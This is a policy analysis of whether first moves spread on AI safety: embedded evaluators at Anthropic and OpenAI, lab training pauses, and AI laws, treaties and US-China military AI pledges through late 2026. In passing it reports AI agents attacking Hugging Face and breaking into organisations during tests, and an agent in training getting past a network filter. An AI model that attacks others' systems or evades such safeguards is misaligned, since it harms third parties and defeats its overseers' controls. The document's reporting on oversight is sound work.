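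The strongest evidence that a framework changed behaviour comes from Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards. To meet its own standard, the company built classifiers, which are separate systems that screen users' questions and the model's answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without something like the RSP. He worked on the policy, so he is not neutral, but he also admits that he is unsure the effort was worth it.

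According to Anthropic, some other companies have since added similar protections against biological weapons. That is a change in behaviour and it came at a cost, but Anthropic describes its own cost as reasonable, and a company can screen for dangerous requests while continuing to train and sell its most capable models.

Companies copied the documents, most of the testing and some of the safeguards. Fewer adopted the promise to halt release and development, and that promise became weaker. In METR's December 2025 comparison, only six of the 12 frameworks had conditions for halting both. Anthropic's was one of the six, but two months later the company made its strongest promises to delay depend on its competitors.

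Laws in California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frameworks, so large developers there can no longer simply abandon them. Karnofsky observes that governments find it much easier to require something companies already do than something none of them does. In his view, regulators have not come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards or a pause.

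## AI companies: outside evaluators and training pauses in 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. This commitment did not depend on Anthropic's competitors, unlike its promises to delay, which it had made conditional on them less than seven months earlier. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

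Embedded evaluators were the first step in a plan to "pace" AI, which means developing it slowly enough for safety work to keep up. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. In the third, their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Evaluators do not themselves slow a company down, but Amodei called them the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic took on the first step alone, and he called on governments to require it of other frontier companies.

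### Nine hours of endorsements

The essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time on a Saturday. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) recorded the responses hour by hour. At about 11 a.m., Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) wrote "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m., Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

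Of these three, only Altman promised to do the same as Anthropic. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that he called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. Musk soon qualified his support, adding that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could choose not to release new capabilities, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, also posted about the idea. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published six days later, cites his post and the other four as calls by AI companies for outside evaluation.

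Altman made his promise two and a half hours after the essay appeared, before Anthropic had given any outside evaluator access. He was therefore responding to a statement, and Anthropic had so far given up nothing. Whether OpenAI would follow in practice depended on the terms it later offered evaluators.

### What each company delivered

Anthropic took 33 days to bring in outside evaluators. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, the non-profit that had compared the companies' safety frameworks, had begun work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers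 could publish. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open.

OpenAI took 65 days to announce its programme. It named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. Apollo described its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce described its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares these terms with METR's at Anthropic and also draws on two UA.News summaries of TechCrunch's reporting, *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* and *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

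| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Models and data | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Code, datasets, training results and partly trained models, limited to agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
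| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | Employees OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others | Published terms list no right to interview employees |
| Publication | Its own findings, with no company veto | Two reports | One report, covering released models only |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute in public | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

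OpenAI also restricts what Apollo can publish from conversations with employees. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it must either establish what an employee said independently or get OpenAI to attest to it formally. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose that it declined. An employee who tells Apollo about a problem may therefore give it a lead but no publishable evidence.

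METR has a different task at OpenAI than at Anthropic. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests missed. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its attempts at a task.) METR can set its own priorities and test partly trained versions of the model, but only within that run. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to let METR test the systems that monitor models for misbehaviour.

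Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some findings. Mowshowitz is glad OpenAI is getting the help but thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which is closer to consulting than to outside oversight.

Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is the only one in the top tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and needs permission to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Accenture, and in October it was in early talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

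### What a redaction can remove

METR published a report from inside Anthropic on 5 November, three weeks after the company announced the arrangement. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this report, although in October it had described much narrower grounds for redaction. The company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

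METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. Readers without access to that evidence cannot check whether METR chose the best interpretation.

Anthropic said the redactions targeted information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Coe and Vaynman described the same difficulty with weapons inspections, where the access that would reassure a rival may also help that rival. A competitor deciding whether to match Anthropic's restraint cannot see the redacted evidence, so it has to rely largely on METR's judgement. An evaluator that both sides trust can reduce this problem, and METR now works inside both companies.

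### The case against OpenAI's programme

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. It can ask for more during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Several safety researchers told MPR News that the whole programme fell well short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

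Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would discourage employees who wanted to report something privately. Von Arx also said that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Assessors can request a document only if they know it exists, and reading those messages is a good way to find out.

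OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors may ask to speak to employees it has not approved and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, described the access as deep and said it covers some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. According to Transluce, the two sides intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027, which gives some support to the idea that access will grow, but they have not settled the details.

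Access to unreleased models and raw reasoning is more than outside testers have usually had, but less than an employee has. Altman promised employee-level access, so the critics are right that OpenAI has not yet kept his promise. Mowshowitz considers the programme good news and the assessors credible, but he objects that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling a different commitment, made under a White House agreement in late September, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

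Mowshowitz later extended part of this criticism to Anthropic. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he judges that the commitment to employee-like access has not fully survived at either company. He attributes this to intellectual property, which even a well-meaning company wants to protect.

### Measured against the evaluators' own standard

OpenAI's point about standards is only partly true. The AI Evaluator Forum had published its five minimum conditions two months before OpenAI announced its programme, and more than 100 people had signed them. The conditions were not neutral, because evaluators want more access and more freedom to publish, and the signatories included the chief executive of Transluce and a member of METR's policy staff who signed in a personal capacity. They are still useful for comparing the two companies because they apply equally to both.

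The letter asks for outside evaluators to have the same access as a company's own highly privileged employees, except only to data belonging to customers and other third parties. METR's access at Anthropic comes close but doesn't cover model architecture, and no evaluator at OpenAI has access near that level. The letter also asks for candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff, which is hard to reconcile with a list of approved employees.

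OpenAI comes closer than Anthropic to meeting the letter's call for several organisations with different expertise. It started with four, while Anthropic has given full access to one. Four assessors with narrow tasks may find things that one with broad access would miss, but each can see only part of the company. For example, a problem that shows up in the gap between training and daily use might fall outside all four assignments.

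Both companies fall short of the third condition, transparency, in a similar way. The letter would allow redactions only through a time-limited process, and only to protect interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security. Anthropic's right to remove "any non-public information" from METR's November report is broader than that, as is OpenAI's right to request redactions from Transluce. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But it will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and this kind of direct reporting to a company's overseers is one of the letter's requests.

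Some evaluators are more independent than others. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and has editorial control of its report, whereas SecureBio cannot publish without Anthropic's approval. Mowshowitz cites a report that Goodfire turned down an offer from OpenAI to buy it for more than $5 billion, which suggests that Goodfire has some independence but also that OpenAI has a close commercial interest in it. OpenAI and Anthropic each choose their own evaluators. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, quoted by the Los Angeles Times, warned in September that such audits would be voluntary and company-controlled until the companies made firm terms public.

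Protection from retaliation is the hardest condition to assess. Transluce can appeal disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, and it has no fee to lose. But the letter also recommends protection against lawsuits, and the published terms do not list any.

### Why OpenAI let assessors in

The sequence of events fits the claim that early commitments lead others to follow. Anthropic made a commitment, OpenAI made the same one that afternoon, and both then brought in outside evaluators. But OpenAI had other reasons to do so.

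OpenAI had more reason than any other company to invite outsiders in, because a large group of its AI agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July. It had already supported an outside investigation of the attack. Amodei gave the attack as one of his two main reasons for the essay, along with AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI. He argued that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to them. Altman also said that pacing had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI "in recent weeks", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, and those discussions began before the essay.

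Both companies were also under political pressure. Congressional elections were seven weeks away, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a dire warning about AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it didn't choose. President Trump, however, resisted a slowdown, and David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, he would treat their statements as electioneering or an attempt to capture the regulators.

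In November California sued OpenAI, calling the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The lawsuit may have affected how OpenAI presented its programme, but it could not have prompted the programme, because OpenAI had been negotiating with outside reviewers since at least October.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a more serious candidate. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed this political pledge on 29 September. According to Anthropic, the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI wrote in November that its assessments "also support our commitments" under the accord. ITPro treats this as an admission that political pressure forced OpenAI to act, but the statement doesn't establish that, since a company can meet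 an obligation with something it already intended to do.

Altman made his promise 17 days before the companies signed the accord, so the accord cannot explain why he made it, but it may explain what OpenAI eventually delivered. OpenAI has provided the independent assessment that the accord called for, but not the employee-like access that Altman promised. Its performance so far matches the accord, the weaker commitment, which it shared with its main competitors.

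Without Anthropic's example, OpenAI would probably still have invited some outsiders in after the July attack. Anthropic's essay added a specific standard, employee-like access, which Altman adopted within hours. This is the part of OpenAI's promise most clearly due to Anthropic, but OpenAI has not provided that access.

Anthropic's influence could have been indirect, through the accord. Amodei says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the accord "advocated similar steps", and his first essay may have helped to get those steps included. But six companies signed the accord together, which removed the main risk of going first. If the accord moved OpenAI to act, the case is better evidence for joint commitments than for unilateral ones.

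In the same essay, Amodei describes a different mechanism, which works through recruiting. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This would mean that companies follow to avoid losing talented staff, whether or not they trust Anthropic. The evidence is Amodei's own recollection. Mowshowitz points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, which could lead competitors to overestimate how much recruits care. The mechanism also gives companies more reason to copy practices that job applicants can see. An applicant can easily learn that a company has embedded evaluators, but is less likely to ask whether those evaluators can read the company's Slack.

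Google, Meta and xAI accepted outside evaluation in principle when they signed the accord. Microsoft was not one of the six signatories. Signing is the weakest form of following, because it does not settle who the evaluators will be, what they can see or when they will start.

### The pauses from July to November

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by AI company employees, said that every company faces pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic still each stopped some of their work in the following months. OpenAI described its summer pauses in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its own in a 31 August post. The Associated Press and the Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's September pause. The last row of the table comes from *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

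| Company | What it stopped | What happened first | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | The Hugging Face attack in July | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same attack, and concern about Astra's hacking ability | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside tests of hacking ability, and riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests | Several weeks |
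| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | An agent in training got past a network filter on 20 September | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | No incident, according to Anthropic | At least six weeks |

The first four pauses each followed failures of the pausing company's own systems. They were unilateral, since neither company waited for the other, but they look more like reactions to accidents than attempts to lead. Anthropic's summer pause came in the same period as OpenAI's, but Anthropic's own break-ins are enough to explain it. If anything spread between the two companies, it was probably alarm about the accidents. Other developers could learn about the danger from the published incident reports and didn't have to infer it from a competitor's pause.

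ETV Bharat reported in mid-September that Meta had also delayed a model over safety and security concerns. But Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, so he does not seem to have been following Amodei.

Anthropic's November delay is a better test of leadership than the earlier pauses because no accident forced it, which makes it closer to voluntary restraint. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. It moved the start from November to January to improve security and alignment, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by then. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

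Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the plan. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would use up about half of it. But ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing AI twice as quickly as the year before. At that speed, a company that stopped all work for six weeks would still do about 1.8 times as much as in the previous year, and Anthropic stopped only part of its work.

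Freedom Bunker, which is not a reliable outlet, also reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. If the report is right, it suggests that Hassabis's endorsement of Amodei's essay in September had little effect on Google's release schedule. But Amodei had not asked companies to stop releasing models, so Google could have endorsed the essay sincerely and kept to its plans. The releases also don't show that Google ignored Anthropic's delay, which Amodei announced only on 30 November.

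The second essay also gives an unusually direct measure of the pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long. He may have chosen a short wait for Anthropic because the practice is new, and he has said that the company's wait could get longer.

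## Governments: first AI laws, treaties and military pledges

A waiting period like the one Amodei wants from Congress would bind American companies but not Chinese ones. A government that legislates before its rivals therefore takes a similar risk to a company that pauses alone, although it can bind every company that sells in its market.

The European Union took that risk with its Artificial Intelligence Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The act bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens by their social behaviour. It sets stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risk of serious harm. It was the first broad AI law, but China had already imposed binding rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022 and public chatbots in 2023.

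How much the EU gave up is hard to measure. As with lead solder, foreign companies can't undercut European ones in Europe by ignoring the rules. But the EU risked losing investment and waiting longer for new products. In 2024 Meta kept a model that handles both images and text out of Europe, and blamed unpredictable regulation.

### Which governments passed similar laws

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. It is one of the laws most similar to the EU's AI Act. Like the EU's act, it puts extra duties on systems used in areas such as health care, hiring and lending, requires labels on AI-generated content, and applies to foreign companies. But it has no list of banned practices, and its largest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Under the EU's act, a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to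 €700 million for a banned practice. The South Korean government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

Vietnam and Kazakhstan passed laws that sort AI systems by risk in late 2025. Japan passed a law in May 2025 that mainly promotes AI and contains no penalties. Brazil's Senate approved a risk-based bill in December 2024, but the lower house still had to approve it. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025 when its parliament was prorogued. Britain still had no general AI law in September 2026, when a parliamentary committee called for one.

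Some of this is probably imitation, because several governments are unlikely to have separately invented the same division of systems into risk levels. But South Korean legislators had been working on AI bills for years, and every government was responding to the same sudden spread of chatbots after 2022. The EU's example seems to have influenced the form of these laws more than the decision to pass them. The penalties spread least, which resembles what happened when companies copied one another's safety frameworks. Neither the United States nor China, which have the most advanced models, adopted a general law like the EU's.

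### Companies that follow the rules without following the example

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of EU rules beyond Europe the Brussels effect, and distinguishes two forms of it. In one, other governments pass similar laws. In the other, companies apply European rules worldwide because that is cheaper than running two versions of a product. For example, if following the rules outside Europe would cost a company €10 million a year and a separate version for other markets would cost €15 million, the company will follow the rules everywhere. If the separate version would cost only €5 million, it will follow them only in Europe.

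The company responds to the size of the EU market and the threat of a fine, and its calculation has little to do with whether the EU's commitment is costly or credible as a gesture. It would respond in the same way if the EU had been the last to legislate. The effect is also likely to vary within one product. The results of a developer's pre-release tests for dangerous abilities hold wherever it sells the model, but it can easily switch a filter or a label on in one country and off in another.

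Companies responded differently to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which the European Commission published in July 2025 as a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, leaving out those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

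Meta still had to follow the law after refusing to sign the code, so it mainly missed out on an easier relationship with the regulator. Because the law applied either way, the signatures are weak evidence of whether companies would have accepted these duties without it. Several signatories had also already published safety frameworks much like those the safety chapter requires.

The EU has since postponed part of its own commitment. According to The National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Most of those duties had been due to start six days later. The amendment also added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, but it delayed the most burdensome part of the EU's commitment. Governments that had cited the European deadlines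 as a reason to act quickly now have less reason to do so.

### California and New York

The clearest case of one government copying another comes from two American states. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models and to hire outside auditors. A year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report dangers.

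New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California acted. That version prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December only after legislators agreed to amend it to match California's law. Her office said the amended act built on California's framework.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
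|---|---|---|
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Developers with the main duties | Those using more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, with annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required |
| Ordinary deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
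| Supervision | Existing state offices | A new office in the financial regulator |

California's example strengthened the case for a New York law but also led to weaker provisions. New York went further than California on reporting, repeat fines and supervision, but it gave up more than it added. The amended act dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the only provision that would have barred a company from releasing a model, and cut the largest fines, which had been $10 million and $30 million.

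The largest developers sell in both California and New York, and a company that has already prepared a framework for California can use most of it in New York. Matching laws therefore add little burden, and companies prefer them to two conflicting sets of rules. The two states were not rivals in the sense that matters for arms control. In the threshold model described earlier, New York needed only one other actor to go first.

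The federal government responded by trying to stop the states. A proposed moratorium on state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal funds from states that had them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it can make passing one more expensive. Trump has since said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The state laws bind most of the leading American developers, but a foreign government deciding whether to follow would also see that the president wants to overturn them.

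### The first AI treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first legally binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties to the framework convention agree to make sure that AI is used in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention had 21 signatories by 15 June 2026, when Albania signed, according to the Council of Europe (2026). They include the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan.

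The EU ratified the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* on 15 May 2026 and appears to have been the first to do so. The Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the treaty gives no date on which it took effect for the EU. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU isn't a member state. Its 27 countries are members but have left it to the EU to join on their behalf, so the three will presumably have to come from countries outside the EU, such as Norway, Switzerland or Britain.

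The EU took on few new burdens by ratifying first. In a declaration reproduced in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie*, it names the AI Act and other existing EU law as the means of carrying out its obligations. Political opposition also seems to have been modest. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The treaty mostly added an international commitment to rules the EU already had, rather than making it a first mover. That commitment may still have some value, since a later European Parliament that wanted to repeal much of the AI Act would also have to consider the treaty.

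The convention is poorly suited to drawing in rivals. It excludes national defence and lets each party choose how to address the risks from private companies, which build the most capable models. China did not help draft it, so it can join only by invitation after the treaty enters into force. Two years after opening for signature, the convention had fewer signatories than the Mine Ban Treaty had full members after nine months. That comparison is a little unfair because the EU's single signature represents 27 countries, but the AI convention also requires less of its parties.

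### Pledges on military AI

Military AI is a more direct test of the claim about first movers, because a state that keeps people involved in its decisions may be slower than an enemy that does not. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Scharre and Lamberth examined past attempts to limit weapons, from the crossbow to cluster bombs, and concluded that a weapon's military value most influences whether states want to restrict it. During a war, they argue, fear of enemy reprisal restrains armies more than international disapproval does. If they are right, a unilateral pledge to use AI cautiously is likely to last only as long as the other side is also cautious.

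In February 2023 the United States issued a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, and invited other states to endorse it. It calls for measures such as legal reviews, careful testing and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. By late 2024 nearly 60 states had endorsed it, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, but China, Russia and India had not. Most of the endorsers were already American allies or partners. The United States gave up little, because its Defense Department had followed its own directive on autonomous weapons since 2012. CSET counts unilateral policy statements and votes in international bodies as ways to tie a government's hands, but this declaration is not binding and constrains governments only weakly.

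The United States changed the text to attract other governments. The first version said that states should keep human control over all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. The revised version of November 2023 gained more endorsers but was a weaker commitment, because it left out that sentence, the part that applied most directly to Russia and China.

The United States moved first on such statements, but its support also proved temporary. In September 2024 it was one of about 60 states that endorsed a non-binding "blueprint" on military AI at a summit in Seoul. China, its main rival, did not endorse it. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries at a further summit in Spain in February 2026 endorsed its declaration, and that neither the United States nor China was among them.

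### Human control of nuclear weapons

The pledge on nuclear weapons remained in place separately. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. They described this as long-standing policy. The three allies made the pledge jointly but did not wait for Russia or China, so it was unilateral with respect to their rivals.

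In May 2024 Paul Dean, an American arms control official, said that Washington would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia. Six months later, in Peru, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Russia did not take part.

Dean's request is good evidence that American officials wanted other countries to match the 2022 pledge, and that China had not yet done so. It also makes it unlikely that China's later agreement was pure coincidence. But Xi agreed to joint language at a summit rather than issuing a statement in reply, and he did so after the two governments had held talks on AI in Geneva that May and American officials had pressed the subject for months. The earlier pledge probably gave the negotiators a model and made the American request more credible, but the agreement itself came from negotiation, and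 both leaders committed at the same time.

The wording supports this reading. The allies' text covers actions that inform a decision and actions that carry it out, which would include parts of early warning and targeting. The sentence agreed in Peru covers only the decision to use the weapons. A government could accept it and still let AI judge whether an attack was under way, then leave a president a few minutes to act on the result. If China was answering the allies, it accepted only the less demanding part of their pledge.

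There is no sign that China gave up anything it wanted, either. A machine that could launch nuclear weapons on its own would threaten the leaders who owned it, and the Communist Party, which insists on political control of the army, has particular reason to refuse one. As with Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, both sides could promise restraint partly because neither valued what it was giving up. The incentive to cheat in secret seems weaker here than it was with biological weapons.

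### Washington and Beijing in autumn 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI again at a summit in Washington in September 2026. They set up a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither government's text on the agreement limits what either country may build or use. The two texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

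Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That agreement would cover far more than nuclear weapons, but VOA did not find it in any written statement from the talks. The two leaders did put other commitments in writing that day, in a declaration with Vladimir Putin that The National published in full in *'Nuclear war cannot be won'* (2026).

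China described the conversation differently. Its state news agency, Xinhua, reported that Xi had said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry named no limits on military systems in its account, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The only source for the understanding on military operations is therefore one American official, and a government that has not made a promise publicly faces few consequences for ignoring it.

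Even if both governments confirmed the understanding, they would have to settle what it means. For example, they would have to decide whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike, a question raised in Centrum.cz. An operation with 500 strikes could therefore require one human decision or 500. Scharre and Lamberth consider clear lines essential to arms control, and point to the simplicity of rules such as "no gas". A rule that no major operation may proceed without a human involved is harder to interpret, because "major" and "involved" are both open to argument. By 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

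Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to decide faster than its enemies. He expects commanders under pressure to rely on a machine's recommendations if no limits are defined. A rival can count missile silos by satellite but would have trouble telling whether an officer weighed a recommendation or merely approved it.

Neither side has made a binding first move in these talks. The firmest action around the Shenzhen meeting came on 16 November, when the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. These rules bind American companies and cost them sales, but their purpose is to hold China back, not to restrain the United States. CSET warns that a government can weaken one signal by sending another that contradicts it. Bessent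 maintained that the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with competition, but in the same interview he called the lead of American laboratories the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both want AI regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but he also opposes anything that would control the technology. These mixed signals give Chinese officials little basis for estimating how long any American restraint would last.

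Analysts expect modest results from US-China AI talks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He thinks Trump is comfortable talking because he is confident that the United States is ahead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. It might therefore use an American pause to do so.

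Officials and analysts do expect the two sides to match each other's steps on sharing information. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The incident channel could cover accidents such as an AI agent breaking into another country's computers. In VOA, Chan gives the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks, and says news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

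Both sides would gain from such warnings. If an American AI agent entered a Chinese power grid by accident, Washington would want Beijing to believe that it was an accident, and Beijing would want to know before it retaliated. Warnings fit the assurance game much better than limits on capabilities would, so if one side moves first, the other is more likely to reciprocate.

The United States could make a binding commitment without waiting for China by passing a federal law that requires major companies to report serious AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic reporting system of this kind, and that the two would then have to agree on what to share. California already requires such reports and New York soon will, but they go to state offices. A federal law would be fairly cheap, and useful at home even if China never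 matched it. It would not fully solve the problem of trust. Triolo thinks how long a channel for sharing reports lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information, since an honest account of how an AI system broke into a network may also teach a rival how to do it.
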